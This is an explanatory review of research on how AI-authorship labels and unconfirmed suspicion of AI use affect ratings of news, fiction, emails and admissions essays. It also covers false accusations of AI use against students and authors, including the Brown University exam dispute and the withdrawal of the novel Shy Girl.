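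On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71.

| | No notice | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of correct posts over false ones | 0.84 points | −0.09 points |

Readers could tell the correct posts from the false ones fairly well without the notice, but when it was shown they rated the false posts at least as credible as the correct ones.

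The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which hurts a correct one. A simpler possibility is that the red warning at the top of a post may have made readers less sure of themselves. The researchers had chosen correct posts that a pilot group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5, and uncertainty would tend to pull high ratings down and low ratings up. But readers would have had to become very unsure to erase the whole difference between the two sets of ratings.

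A sample of just over 400 is small for a claim about the public, though each person rated eight posts and the result is far too strong to be chance variation among readers. Another reason not to rely on the result is that it rests on only four false posts. The notice raised the credibility of false posts about food by about a full point for people with average attitudes to AI, so the rise on the other topic was presumably much smaller than the average of 0.71. The participants were also unusual. About 88% were 40 or younger, 85% had a degree, and the researchers note that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal with more people and more items. The Chinese result is a good reason to test a warning before using it on health information, but it doesn't show what labels usually do.

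### Liking

The penalty for creative writing seems harder to remove than the one for news. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants, who gave poems and stories lower ratings when they believed that AI had written them. The researchers spent about two years trying to remove the penalty, but nothing they tried reliably helped. They varied the genre, narrator and emotional tone, and replaced human characters with aliens and robots. They asked readers to judge coherence and logic instead of art. They also had people read about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, and gave the software a name and a gender.

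Describing the AI as a tool that a human writer had used didn't help either, even when the text was an award-winning story by a person. The best explanation in the data was that readers found the work less authentic. However, Dolan gives no effect size, and with this many participants even a small penalty would show up repeatedly, so a "persistent" penalty isn't necessarily large.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. In the experiment, 254 Americans each read one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attributed to a human writer, to Claude or to no one. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the averages were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the results are compatible with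 no penalty or with one of more than half a point, and they can't contradict the other 16 experiments.

The study did find that the author's name had a large effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed a typical writing time of 148 minutes with the human name and 6 minutes with Claude's. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, whichever name they saw. Readers may reward effort, or they may assume that a story they liked took a long time to write. The averages also don't show that readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while readers with a high opinion were not.

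Sometimes the text matters more than the label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied the actual and stated authors of relationship advice. Participants rated the AI-written advice higher on overall quality whichever label it had. However, 31% failed a check of their memory of the task, so many of them may not have taken in the label.

Readers who enjoy a story less because it is labeled as AI-written aren't making a factual mistake. Someone who values fiction partly as contact with another person loses something on learning that no person wrote it. But the label shouldn't lower ratings of coherence and logic, because a story's logic doesn't depend on its author.

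### The disclosure paradox

Outside experiments, most labels depend on writers admitting that they used AI. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested how this admission affects trust in the writer. They had 547 people read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, had used AI to help refine it, or had left all the writing to an AI tool without checking it. The table gives average trust in JT on a seven-point scale.

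| Stated author | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Afterwards, participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. They also expected disclosure to hardly affect their own view of a text (an average of 4.17, where 4 meant no change). Sahebi and colleagues call this mismatch the disclosure paradox, in which people want writers to disclose AI help but think less of those who do.

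The paradox is narrower than its name suggests. The question about expectations concerned someone who had used AI "to help them" write, while the largest penalty was for text that AI had written alone. AI help lowered trust in JT by 0.79 points for social media posts, where the paradox holds, but by only 0.15 points for emails, which was not statistically significant. People also sometimes foresee their own reaction. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants predicted that AI labels would make headlines seem less accurate to them.

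Part of the penalty is reasonable, because participants were rating how honest, sincere and dependable JT seemed, and a message that JT neither wrote nor checked reveals little about JT. Their answers about the information itself are harder to defend. Their willingness to use it in forming their own opinion fell from 5.55 for JT's own email to 4.23 for the AI's, although both emails argued for remote work in the same words.

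Whether or not the penalty for labelled text is fair, it gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI, because those who hide it keep the reader's trust unless the reader becomes suspicious anyway. If careful, honest writers disclose and careless ones don't, some of the better machine-assisted texts will carry labels, and readers who avoid labelled work will avoid the careful writers instead of the careless ones.

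### Spillover to unlabelled content

Labels might also change how people judge unlabeled content. Research on fact-checking has found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make headlines without warnings seem truer. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, this happens even when researchers explain to participants how they chose what to label.

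Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same thing with AI images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts. Six contained real news photographs, and the other six contained images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Some participants saw no labels. The others saw three of the six fakes labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, the researchers asked whether the event in the picture had really happened.

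On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a fake image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label had about the same effect. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, a spillover about a fifth the size of the direct effect. The earlier paper *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports similar direct effects. In its two experiments, labels on AI images lowered belief in their implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, with smaller effects on willingness to share.

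The spillover was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled fakes (0.011, not significant), although the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, most of the spillover was beneficial, because people became more confident about events that had happened. For one viewer, the estimates add up to a gain in accuracy of about 0.27 from the three labelled fakes and 0.14 from the six real photographs, and a loss of 0.03 from the three unlabelled fakes.

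A platform that labels only a few fakes could still do harm. Suppose each unlabelled fake gains the full 0.019 in belief, however many labels people see. Then labelling a share c of the fakes lowers total belief in fakes only if

0.091 × c > 0.019 × (1 − c),

which means that c has to be above about 17%, or one fake in six. The spillover would probably shrink if labels were rare, so the true threshold may be lower.

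For text, Altay and Gilardi found no significant spillover, even when they labelled only half of ChatGPT's headlines. In their second experiment, the change for unlabelled headlines was 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. A spillover as large as the one for images would be about 0.095 points on their scale, which is just inside that interval, so text may have the same small spillover.

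### Why the results conflict

The studies used different scales, so the table converts each change into a percentage of the distance between the ends of the scale.

| Study | What people judged | AI label compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | Accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines | No label | −4.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | Accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines | No label | −2.4% |
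| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of a policy article | No label | −4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Support for the policy | No label | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for a policy | No label | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Chinese experiment | Credibility of correct posts | No label | −5.2% |
| Chinese experiment | Credibility of false posts | No label | +18% |
| Todasco and Cesare | Quality of a short story | Human name | −3.3% (not significant) |
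| Sahebi and colleagues | Trust in the sender of an email that AI wrote alone | Human author | −24% |

Much of the apparent conflict between findings disappears when the outcomes are considered separately. An AI label usually lowers accuracy ratings by a few per cent. It hardly affects opinions about policy, presumably because these depend on people's values and on the arguments, which the label doesn't change. Trust in a person falls a great deal when readers learn that the person didn't write the message.

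The two studies still disagree about judged accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found a drop and Gallegos and colleagues did not. Sample size is probably not the main reason, because the second study was large enough to detect a three-point difference in support on a 100-point scale. The main reason may be the wording of the labels. The label in the first study named ChatGPT, at a time when many British adults had barely heard of it, while the label in the second credited "an expert AI model" trained in American policy. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the word "expert" may have offset a penalty for AI.

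Unless told otherwise, readers apparently assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition. The label had no significant effect when they explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they explained that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell by about as much as when they gave no definition. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* similarly reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". Fiction seems to be an exception, since Raj and his co-authors found the full penalty even when a person had used AI as a tool.

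The stated reason for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu of generated news images, in which people reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used AI to save money.

So can the surroundings. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written, summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Altay and Gilardi cite a study of headlines in which the penalty was 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label and 3.6 when they saw both. A mixture invites comparison, and it may also give away what the experiment is about. Real news feeds are mixtures, so experiments that show each person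 a single text may understate the effect there. (People and AI judges who compare two labelled outputs side by side come up in the section on human feedback.)

Finally, some people don't notice labels or don't believe them. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of participants could not recall the author they had just seen. In Sahebi and colleagues' study, 22% of those told that AI alone wrote the message got the author wrong, compared with 4% of those told that JT alone wrote it. People scrolling through a feed probably miss labels more often. Given this variation, the Social Science Research Council concluded in 2026 that labels modestly reduce credibility on average but are not reliable enough to use alone.

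### More accurate or more negative

For text, the evidence so far is that AI labels make readers slightly more negative and no better at telling true from false. More distrust could still bring them closer to the truth if they started out too trusting. Whether it does depends on how much of the labelled material is false. Suppose a label lowers every accuracy rating by the same amount d, and a share f of the labelled claims is false. Ratings of false claims then move d closer to the truth and ratings of true claims move d further away, so the average improvement is

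d × f − d × (1 − f) = d × (2f − 1).

A label that lowers belief equally in every claim improves readers' judgment overall only if more than half of the labelled claims are false. In the 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, about a fifth of chatbots' news answers had major accuracy problems. If a label lowered belief equally in 100 such answers, it would improve readers' judgment of about 20 and worsen their judgment of about 80.

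The image experiments had better results because the labelled images were fakes that fact-checkers had already exposed, so f was close to 1. "AI-generated" is also much more informative about a picture that looks like a news photograph, because it suggests that no camera recorded the event, whereas a sentence about the same event can be true whoever wrote it. For false text, Altay and Gilardi recommend a label that calls it false. Someone has to check the claim first, but in their experiment this label lowered belief about three times as much as the AI label did and did not significantly affect the true headlines around it.

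## How unconfirmed suspicion lowers ratings

Most texts carry no label. A teacher reading an essay or a manager reading a cover letter may suspect that a chatbot wrote it but rarely finds out. The suspicion penalty is the drop in a text's rating caused by this suspicion. It is harder to measure than the label effect because researchers can assign labels at random, whereas readers decide which texts to suspect, and they may suspect a text because they already think it is bad.

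### Does suspicion lower the rating, or does weak writing raise suspicion?

Suppose that half of 100 essays are strong and half are weak. Readers give every strong essay 4 out of 5 and every weak one 2, whoever they think wrote it. Because they associate chatbots with weak writing, they suspect 60% of the weak essays and 20% of the strong ones of being machine-written. The suspected essays then average 2.5 and the others 3.3, although suspicion hasn't lowered any rating.

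Some people use "AI" as a word for bad writing. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found 36 that accused the book of being AI-written. One reviewer made the accusation in 2024 about a book from 2018. Another complained in 2025 that a book from 2019 "read like copied from ChatGPT". Both books are older than ChatGPT, so these reviewers can't have recognised its writing. Dibia concludes that they were complaining about quality. These two cases show that this happens but not how often, since a chatbot could have written most of the other accused books.

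The same problem affects research on poetry. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers struggled to tell human haiku from machine-made ones, and their ratings were more closely linked to who they thought had written a poem than to who actually had. The paper argues that poor quality can't be the only reason readers suspected AI, because they would then have recognised the machine poems more reliably. But this argument works only if the machine poems were worse. If they were as good as the human ones, readers who attributed every bad haiku to a machine would have done no better than chance.

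### Admissions essays

Isley and colleagues studied suspicion in real admissions, analysing 7,462 applications to a master's program. The program asks for five essays of 250 to 500 words, and since 2023 it has required applicants to declare that they did not use generative AI. Even so, the share of applicants who submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written rose from 22% in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025, it was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

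The essays improved after ChatGPT appeared. To measure this, the researchers had a language model score each essay on seven qualities and weighted the scores to match admissions officers' ratings. Grammar, style and clarity improved most, especially among international applicants. Gains in substance, such as answering the question or showing leadership, were smaller, and some had begun before ChatGPT.

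The program admitted AI users less often despite their better essays. In 2023 and 2024, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. AI users may have differed from other applicants in many ways, so the researchers adjusted for about 400 facts from the files, including grades, test scores, work history and letters of recommendation. They used double machine learning to predict from these facts how many AI essays each applicant would submit and whether the program would admit them. They then checked whether people with more AI essays than predicted got in less often than predicted.

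With this adjustment, the estimated penalty was 1.5 points per AI essay. When the researchers also held essay quality fixed, it was 2.6 points. The average AI user submitted 2.32 AI essays, so the total penalty was about 3.5 points by the first estimate and 6 by the second. The second estimate's larger size makes sense because AI essays were better on average and good essays help applicants, which offsets part of any AI penalty unless quality is held fixed.

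Neither estimate proves that AI use lowered anyone's chances. The first adjustment removed about four-fifths of the original gap, so other differences between applicants clearly mattered, and some may be missing from the data. Holding essay quality fixed is also a problem, because an applicant who needed a chatbot to reach a given standard is probably a weaker writer than one who reached it alone. Officers may have noticed that weakness elsewhere in the file. Isley and colleagues couldn't check the result against 2025 decisions because the program overhauled its admissions process after seeing their findings.

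### What the admissions officers suspected

The program did not use detectors, so a penalty for AI writing would have had to come from the officers' own suspicions. To see whether they could recognise AI essays, the researchers gave five officers 100 old essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The two halves came from applicants with similar backgrounds. The officers rated each essay on six-point scales for how likely it was to be AI-written and for quality. Four officers finished all 100, and one stopped at 60.

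The officers' AUC (area under the curve) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen AI essay had a 70% chance of getting a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. When officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero also classified it as AI-written 68% of the time. Half of the essays were AI-written, so officers were about 2.1 times as likely to suspect an AI essay as a human one. In the 2024 cycle, GPTZero classified 22% of all essays as mainly AI-written. With the same skill, an officer who suspected an essay from that cycle would have been right only about 37% of the time, though some of the other suspected essays were probably partly AI-written.

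The officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a 0.13-point drop in the quality rating, or 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for the model's quality score, GPTZero's classification and the applicant's background. An essay judged "very likely AI" would therefore score about half a point lower, out of six, than one judged "very likely human". The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.02 to 0.20 points per step. The penalty was largest in the 22 of 460 ratings where an officer chose "very likely AI", so firm belief may matter much more than slight doubt. GPTZero's classification made no detectable difference to the ratings once the analysis included suspicion and quality.

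The researchers compared each officer's ratings with that officer's other ratings, so the result can't be due only to some officers being both stricter and more suspicious. They also adjusted for the model's scores, so it can't be due only to bad grammar, a poor answer to the question or another fault that the model scored accurately.

The adjustments can't rule out faults that the officers noticed but the model's scores didn't capture. Those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the officers' average ratings, so they accounted for only about half of the variation. An officer who found an essay hollow might have both marked it down and suspected AI for that reason. Because the same officer gave both answers, even a perfect measure of quality couldn't adjust for that officer's personal reaction to the essay. If two officers read the same essay and only one is bored by it, that officer may give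 it a lower rating and a higher suspicion score.

### Research abstracts and freelance writers

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 readers with machine learning expertise. They judged research abstracts from before ChatGPT, versions edited by a small Llama model, and versions the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Some readers knew which kind they were reading, while others had to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance, and one reader attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher".

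Readers who guessed at authorship gave good ratings for clarity, completeness, interest and brevity to abstracts they believed were human, and Akpinar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about authorship shaped the ratings. The evidence that suspected AI use lowers ratings is mixed, though. Readers thought only ten abstracts were entirely machine-written, and they rated those slightly higher for clarity and trust than the ones they believed were human. The 43 abstracts they took for AI-edited human work had the lowest averages on all five measures, but the differences were small. The researchers acknowledge that readers may have guessed the author from the quality of the abstract, and one reader gave "easy to follow" as a sign of human writing.

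The comparison between guessers and informed readers is less open to this objection, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. On a scale from −2 to 2, guessers rated their trust in human abstracts at 0.38 on average, and informed readers at 0.78. For AI-edited abstracts the averages were 0.28 and 0.83, and for fully machine-written ones they were almost the same. Guessers commented more on signs of authorship, and informed readers more on missing numbers and results. Having to wonder who wrote a text may therefore lower trust even in human work. Being told "a human wrote this" may also have raised the ratings, and with 69 readers the averages are rough.

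In an older study, *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) found a much larger gap. They showed 940 Americans the profiles of invented freelancers, each with a sample press release. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers reworded three sentences in half of them to sound more like AI. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Participants rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the sample, and at about 40 when they were sure AI had.

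Kadoma and colleagues introduced the term "perceptual harms" for the harm people suffer when others think they used AI, whether or not they did. They examined whether some groups suffer more. Participants suspected AI use in 42% of the samples under men's names and 35% of those under women's. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names more often than white Americans, but this difference was not significant once the analysis included the rewording. Suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and white freelancers. At the same level of suspicion, no group got significantly lower quality ratings or was less likely to get the job.

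The drop from 75 to 40 has the same problem as the officers' ratings, since each participant supplied both the suspicion and the hiring score. The researchers had also told everyone that the freelancers might have used AI. They randomly assigned the rewording, which generally raised suspicion but also made the prose clumsier. In two of the three experiments, reworded samples got lower quality ratings even among equally suspicious participants.

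The names are a better test of whether suspicion lowers ratings, because changing the name on a press release doesn't change the quality of its writing. But the names had too little effect on suspicion. Even if suspicion caused the whole 35-point drop in hiring, suspecting men seven percentage points more often would lower their average score by only about two points. The experiment was too small to detect that reliably, and participants might favour men or women for other reasons.

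### Everyday messages

In everyday messages, people hardly seem to suspect AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written every email. The researchers told one group that Alex wrote it alone, another that AI wrote all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told the rest nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

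| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about the author | 0.43 |
| It could be Alex or AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the author rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

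Reminding participants that AI might have been used lowered the score by 0.30. The reminder was randomly assigned and the emails were identical, so weak writing can't explain the drop. This is the clearest evidence that uncertainty about authorship lowers ratings. However, participants rated Alex, the sender, and people can think less of a sender without thinking the message is badly written or wrong.

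Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly the reminded group suspected AI. If people weigh the two possibilities by how likely they think each is, then

impression when unsure = (1 − p) × impression if human + p × impression if AI,

where p is the believed chance that AI wrote the message. The averages give p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 19%. The true figure could be higher if people give a friend the benefit of the doubt.

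Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found a similar lack of suspicion when AI had actually changed the text. They asked 214 people to rate posts from before 2020, some of which AI had since rewritten, and mentioned AI only after the ratings were finished. The rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, and a penalty of more than about 0.09 points is unlikely given the margin of error. When then asked who had written the posts, participants called the AI versions human as often as they called them AI.

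Almost two-thirds of the participants said afterwards that they had considered whether a post sounded like AI. These participants tended to rate the AI versions lower than the human ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and Joos and colleagues note that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

### What triggers suspicion

Using chatbots doesn't seem to be enough to make people suspicious of others. Zhu and Molnar repeated their experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and found that heavy AI users were no more likely to suspect others. Molnar reports in The Conversation that these users judged senders slightly less harshly when they knew AI had written the message. The frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study were excellent at recognising machine text, but they were told to look for it, and someone with the same skill may not think to check when reading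 a thank-you note.

The setting probably matters more. In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), Molnar contrasts everyday messages with universities, where looking for AI has become part of an instructor's job and vigilance can turn into "full-on paranoia". Molnar and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or a bad experience with AI makes people more watchful.

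The Amazon reviews suggest other triggers for suspicion. Dibia found that 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI alleged AI authorship, compared with less than 6% in each of the seven other categories. A book's subject may lead readers to suspect AI. But all 13 of those reviews concerned three books, and it may well be true that a guide to making money with ChatGPT was written by ChatGPT. Some reviewers of gardening books had more concrete reasons, such as an author who did not seem to exist. In computer security, every accusation was against a guide to the same family of certification exams. Such guides follow a published list of exam topics, so they tend to be formulaic whoever writes them.

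The average penalty across all readers is roughly the share who suspect AI use multiplied by how much they mark the text down. For Alex's emails, the penalty for known AI use was large, but almost nobody suspected AI without being prompted, so the average penalty was close to zero. The admissions officers and the people judging freelancers had to answer a question about AI after each text, so their ratings are more useful for estimating the size of the penalty than how often it occurs in ordinary reading. The real admissions decisions are better evidence of how often it occurs, because nobody asked officers to rate each application for AI use, though the program's ban gave them a reason to watch for it.

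### An experiment that would settle cause and effect

To test whether suspicion lowers ratings, researchers would have to vary readers' suspicion without changing the text. They could prepare two collections of essays, one 10% machine-made and the other 60%, and include the same test essays in both. They would tell each reader the true share of machine-made essays in their collection, then show a test essay first so that the other essays couldn't affect the reader's standards. They would ask about its quality before asking who wrote it. If the test essays got lower ratings in the second collection, their quality could not be the reason.

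The cost of suspicion would then be

average drop in rating / increase in the share of readers who suspect AI.

If the share of readers who suspected an essay rose from 10% to 40% and the average rating fell by 0.15 points, suspicion would lower a reader's rating by about half a point on average. This assumes that the stated share affects ratings only by making readers suspect the essay in front of them. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 700 readers per collection for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.15-point drop.

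A companion experiment would test the opposite direction, whether bad writing causes suspicion. Researchers would make a weaker copy of each essay by removing a step from its argument or adding a contradiction, while keeping the vocabulary, punctuation and sentence lengths almost the same. They would then check whether readers suspected AI more often in the weaker copies. Both effects could be real, and the two experiments would measure the size of each. If half of the test essays also contained a false claim, the first experiment could show whether suspicious readers catch more errors or just rate everything lower.

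## False accusations against students and writers

A teacher who accuses a student of using a machine to write an essay should have to defend the accusation. In practice, the student often has to prove that no machine was involved, and few people keep the records to do that. If the teacher quietly marks the essay down instead, the teacher never has to defend the suspicion.

### From a flag to a demand for proof

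In September 2025, a teacher sent Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school, a screenshot showing that a detector had given a 30.76% probability that she had used AI for an assignment about the music she listens to. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, Ostovitz denied it on the school's online platform and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. At a meeting with her mother in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen Ostovitz's message. Her mother said that after the meeting, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

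Taken at face value, a probability of 30.76% means a person probably wrote the assignment. The school district advises teachers not to rely on detectors and had not paid for this one. The teacher still lowered the grade based only on a screenshot, and it took the family two months and a meeting to change the teacher's mind.

Most accusations start with a hunch or a flag from a detector, which takes the accuser almost no effort. The accuser then asks for an explanation, and the writer has to find drafts, notes or a version history, or talk convincingly about the text. If the writer still denies using AI, a university formally has to prove its charge, usually by showing that it is more likely true than false, while a client or literary agent can often just refuse to work with the writer.

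Even good records don't prove authorship. A version history shows when words entered a file, but a student can retype a chatbot's essay by hand. A missing history doesn't prove anything either, since some people write offline or paste in a finished draft.

John Grady, a teacher near Cleveland whom NPR interviewed, treats a flag from the AI detector GPTZero only as a reason to investigate. He runs every essay through it, and if it reports a likelihood of AI use above 50%, he checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If both numbers are very low, he talks to the student. Students who admit using AI rewrite the essay for less credit.

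### How many students say they were falsely accused

A representative national poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, found that more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors in 2024–25, according to NPR. The figure doesn't show how many of them accused anyone.

In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, about 10% of teenagers said that a teacher had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. The share was 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Latino teenagers and 7% among white teenagers.

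Self-reports can't give the true rate of false accusations, because some guilty students call the accusation false and some innocent students never learn that a teacher suspected them. Suppose teachers at a school of 1,000 correctly accuse 60 students and wrongly accuse 20. If a third of the guilty students say the accusation was false, a survey will find 40 false accusations, twice the true number. If teachers also marked down 30 innocent students without telling them about the suspicion, the survey will miss all of them.

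The gap between groups is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Teachers may wrongly accuse Black students more often, or accuse them more often whether or not the students used AI. Either would be a reason to look for discrimination, but the survey results don't show which is happening.

Accusations also cause distress. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, analysed 3,789 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2024 about AI in schools. Negative emotion was 13 percentage points more common in posts about detectors than in other posts, and 19 points more common in the student forums. They conclude that detectors cause emotional harm, mostly to those with the least power. The comparison can't establish that, because students who have just been accused are more likely to post about detectors than students whose essays passed. The sample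 also included only 204 posts from student forums.

### Four university cases

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when the answer was yes. ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, so its answers could only be based on the wording, which the models of 2023 were bad at judging. The university cleared several students, while at least one admitted having used ChatGPT in the course. The instructor's test could not distinguish the false accusations from those with some basis. The best chatbots of 2026 are much better at judging wording, but a chatbot's claim to remember writing a stranger's essay is still worthless as evidence.

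The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, in late 2024 for allegedly using AI in a remote written exam. The case rested largely on professors' judgment that the answers didn't sound like Yang's own writing and resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. A university panel upheld the charge, but Yang denied it and sued.

Comparing an answer with ChatGPT's is better than relying on a general impression, but two competent answers to the same question will resemble each other anyway. As a control, someone who doesn't know which answers are under suspicion should compare several students' answers with ChatGPT's. If the suspected answers aren't clearly closer than the others, the resemblance is weak evidence.

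The AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking program, flagged an Adelphi University student's history paper, and the university found against the student. In early 2026, a New York court overturned the finding because it had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear the student's record. The court was reviewing the university's evidence and procedure, so its ruling is not independent proof of who wrote the paper.

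The fourth and best-documented case concerns a whole class at Brown University. In March 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, gave 86 students a take-home midterm to be completed without notes or outside help. The average was 96 out of 100, whereas earlier midterms, which Serrano describes as easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Serrano then announced a supervised final and said that he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine skipped the final. Among the 59 who remained, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm without permission.

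Part of Serrano's evidence was that many exam papers proved one result by the same convoluted method instead of the standard short, direct one, and ChatGPT used the same method when he gave it the questions. An odd proof is much more specific evidence of ChatGPT use than a formal tone. But some study partners had also submitted nearly identical papers with identical errors, so a student could have got the proof from a friend, which would also break the exam rules but is a different offence from using ChatGPT.

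The rest of his evidence came from the scores. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, tested innocent explanations, such as a harder final, exam nerves and the fact that a near-perfect score has more room to fall than to rise. If these fully explained the results, most students should have lost a similar number of points, and those who did better on the midterm should generally have done better on the final. In simulated classes built on these assumptions, the correlation between midterm and final scores was about 0.4 to 0.7. In the real class it was 0.06, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100.

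A real link might still produce a correlation that low in a class of 59. To check, Topaz and Bahl used a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the final scores among the students many times and compares the real pairing with the random ones. The real pairing did not show a stronger association. If the link were as strong as the innocent explanations predict, the test would have detected it more than 90% of the time.

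So those explanations fail if both exams measured the same ability. The link between the scores would break if students had not done their own work on the midterm or if the final tested largely different knowledge. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, identify anyone who cheated or justify punishing a particular student. They also decline to estimate how many students used AI, so their analysis doesn't support Serrano's figure of at least 50. The accusation remains disputed, though something clearly went wrong with one of the exams.

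Serrano voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade. This treated everyone alike and required no proof against individuals, but it took marks away from any student who had earned them honestly. The dispute was about conduct and credit rather than accuracy, since nearly all the suspected answers were correct.

### Novels and freelance work

The horror novel *Shy Girl* shows why an accusation against a text and an accusation against its author need separate answers. Mia Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Hachette released a British edition that November and planned an American one for April 2026. Readers complained for months about the prose and a lack of depth. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Hachette pulled the book in March 2026, shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with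 evidence of AI use. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette had investigated and concluded that AI generated large portions of the book.

Ballard denies using AI. She told the *Times* that an acquaintance who edited the self-published version had used it without her knowledge, and that she was taking legal action. Glynn, in *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*, quotes her as saying that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do". By her account, the book does contain AI text, and the dispute is over who added it. Hachette could withdraw the book without resolving that dispute, but the public took the withdrawal as a judgment on Ballard. The criticism that the novel lacks depth would be just as fair if she had written every word.

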